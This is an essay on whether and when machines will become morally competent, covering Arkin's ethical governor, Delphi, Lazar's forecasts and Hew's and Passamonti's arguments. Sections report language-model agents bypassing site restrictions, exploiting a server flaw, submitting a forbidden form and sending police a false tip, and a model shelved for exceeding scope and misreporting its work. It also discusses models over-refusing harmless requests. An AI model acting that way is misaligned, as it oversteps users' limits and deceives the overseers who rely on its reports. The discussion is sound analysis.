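### The argument from need

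Put as premises, the inference runs:

1. Machines will act with more autonomy, and in more open settings.
2. Autonomous action in open settings raises moral choices that nobody can script in advance.
3. To handle those choices acceptably, machines will need moral competence.
4. People will build what they need.
5. So machines will become morally competent.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, came close to this argument when they called the design of artificial moral agents "necessary and inevitable". To support the claim about unscripted choices, they pointed out that hundreds of people may contribute to a machine, working on separate modules at different companies, and that possibly none of them fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. They argued that such a machine must itself be able to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable.

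Their claim of inevitability was fairly modest. They wanted machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and set aside whether a machine could be genuinely ethical. They also declined to predict when, or even whether, people would turn to robots for moral guidance, explaining that "we're not futurists".

Later versions of the argument tend to say that increasingly intelligent and autonomous technologies will "eventually" have to face moral decisions. "Eventually" has the same defect as Moor's "someday", and "face" is ambiguous. A robot vacuum cleaner faces a moral decision, in a sense, whenever a ladybird is in its path, but an ordinary one sucks the ladybird up without registering that there was anything to decide. Researchers have tried to add an ethics module to a prototype so that it would take animals into account, but the vacuum cleaners sold without one clean floors well. Machines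 can therefore face moral decisions for decades without getting any better at making them.

The weak premise is that people will build what they need. People need many things that nobody has managed to build. In this case, they can also grant the autonomy anyway and accept the consequences, or restrict the machine to less demanding settings.

Driverless trains are an early example of autonomy without moral competence. Allen and colleagues described those of 2006, already common at airports, as "ethically oblivious". Rails remove most of the choices a car would face, so the trains could run without anyone deciding what a train should do if five workers were on one track and a child was on the other. On London's Central Line, computers drove the trains through stations, but a human driver stayed in the cab.

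*Why Machine Ethics?* also describes how a credit card company's computer, without human involvement, blocked Allen's card during a drive from Texas to California because a purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home. Allen telephoned the company, and a person removed the block. Allen and colleagues recommended this kind of remedy more generally if machine ethics proved to have clear limits, with more human intervention and less reliance on autonomous systems. If that remedy is available, growing autonomy does not make moral machines inevitable.

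Developments after *Moral Machines* also count against the premise. Autonomous software spread, but Wallach said in the Carnegie Council talk that "not very much" had happened in developing artificial moral agents, and that only a few projects had received substantial investment.

Need still has some influence on whether companies develop moral competence in machines. Allen and colleagues pointed out that a capacity for moral decisions would let companies use machines in places that would otherwise be too risky, which gives them a reason to pay for it. A forecaster can expect more effort where incompetence costs companies more, but the argument from need does not show how long that effort will take.

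### Arkin's military robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the argument to war and worked out his version in far more engineering detail than most. He thought it clear that wars would continue and that armies would eventually use autonomous robots in them. The open question for him was whether such robots could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.

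His laboratory's proposal was the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works roughly as follows:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
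3. If nothing forbids the attack, it checks whether the mission's rules require one. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
4. If they do, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the least harmful combination. It still blocks the attack if the expected damage is too great for the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.

In a simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The weapon data and damage thresholds were hypothetical.

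This system is more than a cash machine because it responds to some of the considerations that matter, but only to those its engineers listed. If the mourners had gathered in an open field, the rule about landmarks would not have protected them, however strongly people feel that nobody should bomb a funeral. Arkin calls this "bounded morality", meaning adherence to moral standards in the situations a system was designed for. The governor also depends on perception. If the sensors misidentify a farmer as a soldier, it will correctly apply the rules for soldiers to a farmer.

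In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin predicted that robots would never be perfectly ethical in battle but could behave more ethically than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It may also avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thought had contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

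The comparison also depends on how badly people behave in war. Arkin cited a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

Comparison with soldiers is a much better standard than the unexplained phrase "ethical robots". In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin made the comparison more specific, proposing that nobody should accept the technology until it outperforms soldiers on noncombatant casualties. Investigators can count casualties, at least in principle, but they would be measuring moral performance rather than moral competence. A robot without anger lacks one common cause of atrocities, but that doesn't mean it understands why atrocities are wrong. This difference may not matter much to the civilians concerned. *Lethal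 autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* also sets a standard of conduct. It requires the weapon to act as a responsible combatant would, and leaves open whether any weapon can.

Arkin was careful about timing. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a January 2008 piece by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted the conclusion of Arkin's first long report on the project. Arkin planned two years of work on the design and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, from about 2010, used the same words, and its list of "daunting problems" had one new entry, telling combatants from noncombatants. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, an IEEE Spectrum guest post based partly on a 2013 article, Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier but said that such robots were "not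 a short-term goal for use in current conflict". Arkin (2015) wrote of a "mid- to long-term research agenda". None of these statements includes a year, so none is a prediction that could have proved right or wrong by now.

The simulations showed that the governor's logic works when its inputs are correct, but not that robots outperform soldiers. Showing that would require casualty records from comparable missions with and without the robots. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin handed in the finished project, got "little or no feedback", and did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use it. This apparent lack of interest suggests that a need for ethical robots may not guarantee that armies will build them.

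Arkin did not assume that the need for moral competence would produce it. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could reduce civilian deaths, which makes sense only if armies might otherwise deploy them too early. He also wanted to limit them to narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to wars between states, where robots would meet fewer civilians. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in such restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but argues that it would still be wrong. Even if Sparrow is mistaken, success at guarding a perimeter would be little evidence of how a robot would behave in a crowded city.

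### Agents that worked around restrictions

Recent evidence from more open settings comes from language-model agents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that a model unable to finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation. In others, models reached public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

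Some of the incidents look more like mistakes than misconduct. One model submitted a form it had been told not to submit, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. In a task involving randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

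Wallach had raised this difficulty years earlier, asking how a system could know that it was in a morally significant situation. A person who invents a witness statement on a real police website has usually noticed that the website is real. If the model failed to notice this, it lacked part of analytical competence, and its ability to discuss false testimony in an essay did not help.

Working around a known restriction is a clearer failure of practical competence, but the model's motive is uncertain. It may have recognised why the restriction was there and overridden it, or it may have treated it as one more technical fault. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says Anthropic warned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations alone. Anthropic was more definite about a set of more serious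 incidents in cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes its diagnosis, which included "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The models in those tests were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the products people use.

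Anthropic's remedies suggest how the October incidents came about. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company was removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. Anthropic was also extending its alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, from coding to web search and computer use. So the models were searching the web and operating computers before that training covered those activities. The argument from need overlooks the possibility that developers will give models autonomy before making it safe.

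Anthropic also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built tools that automatically detect and block such actions. When tested on the reported cases, the tools blocked the actions in all of them. Like Arkin's governor, they intercept proposed actions before the system carries them out. They can make a system's conduct much more acceptable without making the system more morally competent.

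### Whether release decisions tie autonomy to competence

The argument from need would be stronger if developers refused to release an autonomous system until it behaved well enough. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October and designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done.

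Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and worse at keeping within users' limits. It had also improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. If these goals conflict in training, an agent may become both more useful and less trustworthy when working alone. This is only one model, but it shows that practical competence doesn't automatically rise with the ability to work alone.

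The decision also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix the fault, which in this case led directly to an attempt to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause and to train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour, while keeping the same underlying model for later versions.

However, OpenAI's release requirements do not quite amount to moral competence. Staying within scope is a form of obedience, which is often right for an assistant but would be wrong if the instructions were to cover up a crime. Honest reporting is closer to what most people mean by morality. But a model could pass tests of both by learning what the testers reward.

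OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. At each review, the company judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments). OpenAI gives alignment more weight as a model gains access to the outside world, but because it judges the protections together, good monitoring can still make up for some lack of good conduct.

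Both companies have also restricted the environment in which they train models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, in an "offline world" of stored web pages described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI intends to continue this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but did not say what those safeguards would have to achieve. Its public agents still browse the real web. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that the two companies have slowed or paused some training and releases, "but neither is stopping".

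So release decisions tie autonomy to conduct loosely, through standards that each company sets for itself. Even a tight connection would cause problems for a forecast based on autonomy. If developers withheld autonomy until machines were morally competent, forecasters would have to predict when competence would arrive before they could predict the spread of autonomy. Past growth in autonomy wouldn't help them do that, because growth would stall wherever competence was missing. If developers don't withhold autonomy, it can keep growing whether or not machines become competent.

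A past release is better evidence, but how strong it is depends on how strict the review was. Suppose 20% of candidate models have the practical competence a forecaster cares about, and 90% of those pass review. If 30% of the other models also pass, a released model has about a 43% chance of being competent. If only 5% of the others pass, the chance is about 82%. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fail OpenAI's review, but a forecaster can't tell from one failure which of these figures is closer to the truth.

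## The ability to learn morality and why it was hard to date

Growth in capability and autonomy is indirect evidence about when machines will become morally competent. A forecaster could instead ask how a machine might acquire moral competence and estimate how long that would take. People have proposed ways for machines to acquire it since at least 1950, but most of the moral reasoning in today's AI systems came from methods that engineers developed mainly for other purposes.

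Having moral competence is different from being able to acquire it. Moral learning means acquiring or improving moral competence from experience, examples, correction or reflection. A newborn has no moral competence but can learn a great deal. A trained language model is closer to the opposite, because its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can discuss a patient's case very well on Monday and retain nothing of it on Tuesday, unless software saved the conversation.

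The ability to make good moral judgments and the ability to learn morality could arrive many years apart. The forecast "By 2035, an AI system will judge medical dilemmas as well as a good nurse" could come true through one large round of training, but "By 2035, an AI system will pick up a ward's ethics on the job, as a new nurse does" requires a system that keeps learning after release.

### The proposed routes

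The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated the work of programming it by hand. He thought a billion binary digits would probably be enough. He could write about a thousand a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

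Turing's machine would learn partly from rewards, which made whatever preceded them more likely to happen again, and punishments, which made it less likely. He noticed that these signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and got a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore also need to tell the machine things in some kind of language.

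Turing was writing about intelligence in general, not morality, but his change of method shows a difficulty that later forecasters also faced. He could estimate when a handwritten program would be finished because he had figures for the amount of work and how fast it could be done. He expected the child machine to be quicker, but he couldn't calculate how much quicker because nobody knew how many child machines would fail before one succeeded.

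By 2005, researchers typically divided approaches to building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, as Allen, Smit and Wallach did in *Artificial Morality*. In a top-down approach, such as Arkin's ethical governor, programmers write moral principles into the machine, which applies them to each case. Turing had already doubted that rules of conduct could cover every eventuality. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn both on at once.

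Applying principles also takes a lot of understanding. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis on machine ethics, points out that even "do no harm" is useless to a machine that doesn't know what harm is or which actions would cause it. So the top-down route only works if the machine already has a large part of analytical competence.

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or experience. Wallach (2007) traced the idea to several sources, including evolution, developmental psychology and the ordinary engineering practice of adjusting a system until it works. If evolution gave people some of their moral tendencies, perhaps artificial creatures could evolve them too. But Wallach warned that evolving any complex agent inside a computer was difficult.

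In a 2010 interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Colin Allen favoured a hybrid, describing moral agency as a mixture of both processes working at different speeds. People can ask themselves some questions before they act, but they have to return to others afterwards, hoping to respond better next time. Allen thought engineers were "a long way" from building anything so sophisticated. About a year later, he made his more hopeful forecast for functional morality.

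In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton looks to human infants for a model of moral learning. Babies become fluent in a language with little explicit teaching. Railton argues that prediction could explain much of this, whereas many theorists had concluded that babies must be born with a grammar. A baby expects certain sounds to follow others, is surprised when they don't, and adjusts. It learns about people in a similar way. Their behaviour is hard to predict without some idea of what they want and believe, so the baby gradually forms one. By nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do, and by three or four years, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm.

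Railton then asked whether similar general-purpose learning could let a machine pick up the ethically relevant structure of human situations. The machine would need to model people's goals and give those goals some weight in its decisions, but he did not think it would need feelings. Learning to predict might produce the model, which belongs to analytical competence, but it is much less clear why prediction alone would lead the machine to give people's goals any weight. Railton gave no date for either development.

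### Delphi

The best-known attempt to teach a machine morality by example was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started with a language model that had some training in commonsense questions, then trained it on what they called a moral textbook, 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers on everyday situations.

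Each training example paired a situation s with a judgement j, such as "helping a friend" with "it's good". In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) presume that training maximised something like the sum of log P(j | s) over all the examples. This is close to the pretraining objective, except that the model predicts a judgement instead of the next token.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. It could also handle some changes of circumstance. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes a test on 259 situations that the team built by adding context to simple ones. Whenever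 the context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, as an examiner of moral competence would hope.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and rated it as objectionable only at $15 billion. Visitors to its website easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept a set of terms.

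Jiang and colleagues measured some of these faults themselves. They gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that people of a particular identity have a particular human right, and it failed to agree with 1.3% of them. For identities defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people, the figure was about 6%. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Apparently Delphi had sometimes been describing how the world treats poor people, which it could reasonably learn from text, instead of judging how they should be treated.

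Talat and colleagues objected to the whole method. A model trained in this way can at best mimic the people who supplied its examples, who seem to have been mostly white and American. Some of the examples concerned prudence rather than morality, as when Delphi said "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Talat and colleagues also argued that people form and revise their ethics through debate and dissent, and that an average of present opinions can't replace this process. A Delphi trained on majority opinion in 1750 would presumably have found little wrong with slavery, however many examples it was given.

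The designers, Jiang and colleagues, partly agreed. They had taken their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements. Rawls later held that principles of justice should sometimes override common opinion, and the designers recommended that future systems combine both approaches.

### What happened instead

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that developers would have to teach moral sense explicitly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* says that many researchers until recently thought AI systems would need to be programmed with a moral theory, learn values from people's choices, or use some still undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. As it turned out, pretraining on internet text and post-training on instructions and ratings produced a good deal of moral reasoning, which no machine-ethics programme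 had scheduled. Researchers disagree about how much of this reasoning amounts to competence.

Parts of the older proposals resemble what worked. Like Railton's infants, a model in pretraining learns by prediction, with little explicit instruction. Post-training uses rewards, as Turing's child machine did, and his point about information helps explain why the order matters. Rewards alone would teach an untrained model very slowly, but a model that has already learned from a large body of writing about right and wrong needs much less guidance. Jiang and colleagues were also partly right, since post-training now includes a lot of explicit moral teaching, as Lazar notes.

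Pretraining and post-training both seem to matter. Lazar's group tested whether models make coherent choices by gradually strengthening one reason for an option and checking whether the model chose that option more often. A model with only pretraining scored 10%, while the best post-trained models scored between 70% and 80%. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but it suggests that pretraining supplied the raw material of moral reasoning without a stable point of view.

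### Lazar's forecasting error

Lazar admits in a retrospective to not having expected this. In 2019, Lazar and three colleagues got funding for a small project on AI and moral skill, but the systems of the time performed so badly that aiming for even minimal moral competence "seemed hopeless". Until about the middle of 2022, Lazar thought it fanciful that any AI system could have any moral competence, and mostly considered machine ethics as a technical field "a waste of time". After instruction tuning arrived, Lazar's first conversations with ChatGPT were all about moral cases, and Lazar now thinks that the best systems probably reason about morality better than the median person.

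Lazar gives no probability or deadline for this forecast, and people don't always accurately remember what they used to think. Still, "fanciful" is a strong word for something that, by Lazar's own account, began to happen within months.

The mistake was to judge the goal by the methods then available. Lazar considered some of these ludicrous, such as translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language or training a machine on people's verdicts about runaway trolleys. Lazar may well have been right, since neither method produced the later progress. But the failure of several methods is little evidence about a method that nobody in the field is trying.

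To avoid the error, Lazar would have needed repeated measurements of general language models as they grew. One fairly early clue was that GPT-3, a 2020 model, scored 60.2% on Delphi's test when given only the question, but 82.8% when its prompt also contained worked examples. The examples did not change the model, so it must already have learned much of what the test required from ordinary text. The test measures only agreement with crowdworkers, so it would not have shown moral competence, but a series of such results from increasingly large models would have made "fanciful" difficult to defend.

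Lazar would also have needed evidence that modest further training could get a model to use this knowledge when answering ordinary questions. That evidence came from work on making models follow instructions, which a moral philosopher had little reason to read. Even with both kinds of evidence, Lazar would have needed luck to name 2022, but might have justified a forecast of roughly a one-in-four chance within five years.

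At least one philosopher treated the question as open at the time. Railton (2022), in *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, asked whether the kind of learning that had mastered games, images and translation might also enable AI to identify moral issues in situations. He identified the right kind of method but did not offer a date. Oxford posted the recording of his second lecture on 31 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

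### Why the date was hard to estimate

The ability to learn morality was hard to date partly because researchers did not agree on what would count as achieving it. Allen and colleagues observed in 2005 that different strategies need different criteria of success. A program that applies principles succeeds if it applies them correctly, while one that learns from people succeeds if it judges as they do. By the second criterion, Delphi had nearly succeeded in 2021, but Talat and colleagues would not have accepted any score of that kind as evidence of ethics. The standard also changes if people keep renegotiating their norms, so an unchanged system that agreed with the public in 2021 can become steadily less acceptable.

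Nobody knew the mechanism either. Engineers who understand how a machine will work can list the missing parts and estimate the time for each, as Turing did for his sixty programmers. But he expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. This is still broadly true, and Lazar still asks why models learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad moral reasoning, and how far post-training draws out knowledge already in the model. Without answers, a forecaster can't say how much more text or training the next improvement will take.

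Progress in chess was easier to follow because programs beat beginners, then club players, then masters. Moral learning had few such milestones, and when every system fails a test completely, the results can't show whether any is getting closer to passing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* describes the eventual change as a leap from 0 to close to 1. Lazar's group published its first proper evaluation only in May 2025, about three years after the date he gives for the change. Forecasters couldn't rely on the milestones of child development either, because a language model needn't reach them in order. Infants follow another person's gaze by about sixteen months, but a model can write a competent essay on fairness without ever having done so.

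The progress was also a by-product of other work. A forecaster who read only the literature on machine ethics would have seen many theories and a few small prototypes, while the decisive experiments were about predicting text. Stenseke began a thesis in the field in 2020, eager to build moral robots in a laboratory ten metres from the office, and four years later had still not reached the laboratory. Stenseke writes that the outlook for moral machines kept changing unpredictably. Progress that depends on other work could also stall when that work changes. If companies came to train mainly on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, moral reasoning might stop improving even while general capability continued to improve.

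Finally, moral competence depends heavily on what developers choose to train. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested whether models would help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that models should refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the failures to post-training rather than to limits on the models' abilities, and suspects that OpenAI's models failed because of the company's published instructions for them.

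If that is right, when OpenAI's models learn to recognise a bad rule depends more on a decision by the company than on a discovery, and the company could make that decision next month or never. Patrick Hew objects that a trained system's morality comes from its trainers. This may affect who deserves the credit, but it doesn't make the trainers' decisions easier to predict.

### Learning that further training can undo

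A machine can forget what it has learned, but forecasters who predict when it will learn something usually assume that it won't. Turing allowed for forgetting when he remarked that learned processes never produce a completely certain result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), showed that further training can make a model misaligned even when the training data has passed a safety screen. Developers may also undo good conduct by accident while training for something else. For instance, OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own work than the model before it.

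Moral competence may have no single arrival date. The probability that a company's current model meets a standard on a given day can fall over time, whereas the probability that some system has met it *at least once* cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models start below the standard, and that each year they have a 30% chance of reaching it if they are below it and a 10% chance of falling below it if they meet it. After ten years, the probability that they have met the standard at some point is about 97%, but the probability that they meet it then is about 75%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the current model needs the second figure.

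Developers can keep a copy of an older model and go back to it, so the loss is less serious than it would be in a person. But they have to notice the loss first, and they may not want to give up what the newer model does better.

### A test in an unfamiliar community

In a hypothetical fishing village, nobody speaks or writes a dead person's name to the family for forty days after the death. The custom is not in any model's training text. A clinic there uses an AI agent to write its letters, and the agent sends a widow a kind condolence note that names her husband four times. Her sister explains the custom to the agent and asks it not to do this again.

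Delphi would probably have failed at the start. Jiang and colleagues found that it correctly called kissing on the cheek a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Its developers could correct it only by collecting more judgements and training it again. When they did this for queries about social justice and similar subjects, its failure rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The widow's sister cannot retrain an agent, so one that learned from her would need an ability Delphi lacked.

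Leaving the name out of the next letter to the widow would be very weak evidence that the agent had learned the custom, since it might just be following an instruction. Stronger evidence would be a letter to another bereaved family in the village that left out their dead relative's name, while letters to families elsewhere still named the dead. The agent should also give the dead man's name to the pharmacist who has to cancel his prescriptions, because the custom is there to protect the family from distress and the pharmacist needs to know whose medicine to stop.

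Then suppose that a man in the village tells the agent never to give married women their own test results. This is also a correction from a member of the community, and it may describe a real local custom. Many four-year-olds would ask why, and an agent that learned this rule as readily as the rule about names would be good at absorbing norms but poor at moral learning.

Models may have trouble in unfamiliar situations, such as a village with unknown customs. Lazar's group found that models chose less coherently on subjects further from their alignment training. Lazar suspects, though the group has not yet tested this, that the character a model gets from post-training may not extend to unfamiliar situations, where the model falls back on the jumble of viewpoints it had before.

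The agent must also retain what it learned. It could save a note in a file, which should be allowed because nurses write things down too. But a note that says only "do not use the dead person's name" might lead the agent to withhold the name from the pharmacist. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the new one may also interpret the same note differently. The examiner should therefore repeat the test after every update, and a forecast that an agent will pass should state how many updates the agent must retain the lesson through.

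## Arguments that moral machines are not foreseeable

Lazar's view in early 2022 that machine moral competence was fanciful was in effect a forecast that it would not happen. Other philosophers have backed such negative forecasts with arguments, a few of which look like proofs. These forecasts can be as vague as Moor's "someday", so it is useful to ask what observation would show that one was wrong.

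### What "foreseeable" can mean

"Moral machines are not foreseeable" might mean that no method known today would produce one, that none will exist before a certain date, or that none can ever exist. A moral machine built next year would refute the claim that none can ever exist, and it would refute the dated forecast if the date had not passed. It would refute the claim about today's methods only if a critic could show that one of those methods was enough to build it, because somebody might have invented a new method in the meantime.

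Hew (2014) argued in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* that such agents were "a low prospect" with the methods and technology then foreseeable, but explicitly did not claim that they were impossible. The forecast has no end date, so it is hard to say whether it has expired.

In the same year, DeBaets (2014) argued in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good* that people could probably build moral machines. DeBaets thought a moral agent needed a body, the ability to learn, empathy and an orientation towards the good, and that no existing machine came very close to combining them. Both writers had a similarly low opinion of the machines of 2014, but they had quite different expectations of future ones. DeBaets also remarked that few people in 1993 would have guessed what the internet would be like twenty years later, and that guesses about the next twenty years would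 probably be wrong too, which is a reason to distrust both forecasts.

### Hew's criterion

Hew's subject is full moral agency, the status of an agent that can deserve praise or blame. He proposes a test for ruling systems out, but does not try to say what would be enough for full moral agency. He develops the test from the example of a mousetrap. A mousetrap follows a rule to snap shut if the pressure on its trigger passes a threshold. The people who designed, built and set the trap supplied that entire rule, so all the responsibility is theirs rather than the trap's.

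To generalise this, Hew traces a system's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied those suppliers with their rules, and so on. A system may have many suppliers, so the tracing can produce many chains. The system is not a moral agent if every chain reaches humans outside the system after a finite number of steps.

Hew also applies his argument to machines that learn, meaning those that change their own rules in response to experience. A separate program makes the changes, he says, and that program stays exactly as a human programmer wrote it. He finds a similar fixed part in other techniques. In evolutionary computing, a programmer specifies how competing candidate solutions multiply and which ones survive.

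A system could avoid being ruled out by the criterion if its programs rewrote each other in a loop. Suppose program A writes the rules of program B, and B then rewrites A, including the part of A that writes B's rules, until nothing the programmers supplied is left. Tracing A's rules back then leads to B and back to A, but never to a person. Hew thought that nobody in 2014 could foresee how to build this. He suggested that neural networks might offer a way, since each unit could set the rules for others, but added that a network would not qualify if humans had determined its weights by training it.

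Reviewers asked Hew about an adult human in her right mind, whom almost everyone regards as a moral agent. He answered that she is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so at least one chain of suppliers leads from her back to herself repeatedly without having to reach anyone else. The criterion therefore no longer rules her out, though this doesn't prove that she is a moral agent.

Unlike most negative forecasters, Hew also tells ethicists what to watch for, which is a system that rewrites its components so much that nobody can attribute them to a human. He does not specify how much rewriting that takes. He warns against expecting this ability to appear simply because systems become more sophisticated, so a rising trend in capability would not show that it was near.

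### Models that learn from models, and children who learn from parents

Suppose a developer trains a language model, C, partly on essays by an earlier model, B, and partly on B's ratings of C's answers. B learned in the same way from A, which learned from text that people wrote. One chain runs from C through B and A to those people. Another runs from C through the training program to its programmers. All the chains end with humans outside C, so C fails the test.

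Hew rejects the idea that responsibility dwindles over many generations of machines. He argues that a mousetrap is no more praiseworthy if the thousandth machine in a line assembled it. Even if nobody could predict what the line would produce, he assigns the responsibility to whoever chose to start it.

Suppose that C designs a completely new training program and uses it to produce a model that has nothing in common with C. If the company saves the result as a new model, D, then D comes from a chain of designers that began with humans, so the argument implies that it cannot deserve blame. If the company saves the result over C's file instead, C has completely rewritten itself and seems to escape the argument. The two files could be identical, and it is hard to believe that whether a system can deserve blame depends on what the company calls the file.

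Human upbringing raises the same difficulty. A woman of forty has supplied some of her own rules by thinking about them, if we count her as one continuing system. But if we count her as a new system each year, she got her rules from the system she was at thirty-nine, which got them from the one before, and so on back to a baby whose genes and first lessons came from her parents. Her parents are humans outside the system, so she fails Hew's test. Hew avoids this by counting her as one system, which is reasonable. But a model that criticises its own answers and then trains on the criticisms also supplies some of its own rules, and we could count its successive versions as one system too.

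Hew could point out that the model does not choose the program that trains it, but a child doesn't choose how her brain learns either. The remaining difference is that programmers wrote the training program for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the child's brain. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) relies on a difference of this kind. It argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, although some special types of design might provide it. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve inside a computer. Hew's criterion would also exclude these agents, at least as long as a programmer specified how selection worked.

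Design may matter less than either of them supposes. If a couple selected their daughter's genes in the hope that she would be kind, few people would conclude that she could never deserve praise for her kindness. The fact that a machine's rules come from humans is a good reason to hold people responsible for what the machine does, but it does not settle whether the machine could ever share that responsibility.

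### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that moral machines are impossible and bases the argument on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Passamonti applies this to machines that infer moral principles from examples. In the paper's thought experiment, a military drone has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft, to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. The drone has already locked its course onto an airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. It must then work out whether the strike is consistent with all three commitments. If the calculation never ends, the drone will hit the base without having reached a decision.

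The drone's owners might want a second device to confirm in advance that the drone will always reach a decision. Passamonti calls this device a Moral Checking Machine and argues that Turing's theorem makes it impossible. Passamonti concludes that machines of this kind cannot be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all circumstances and in the time available.

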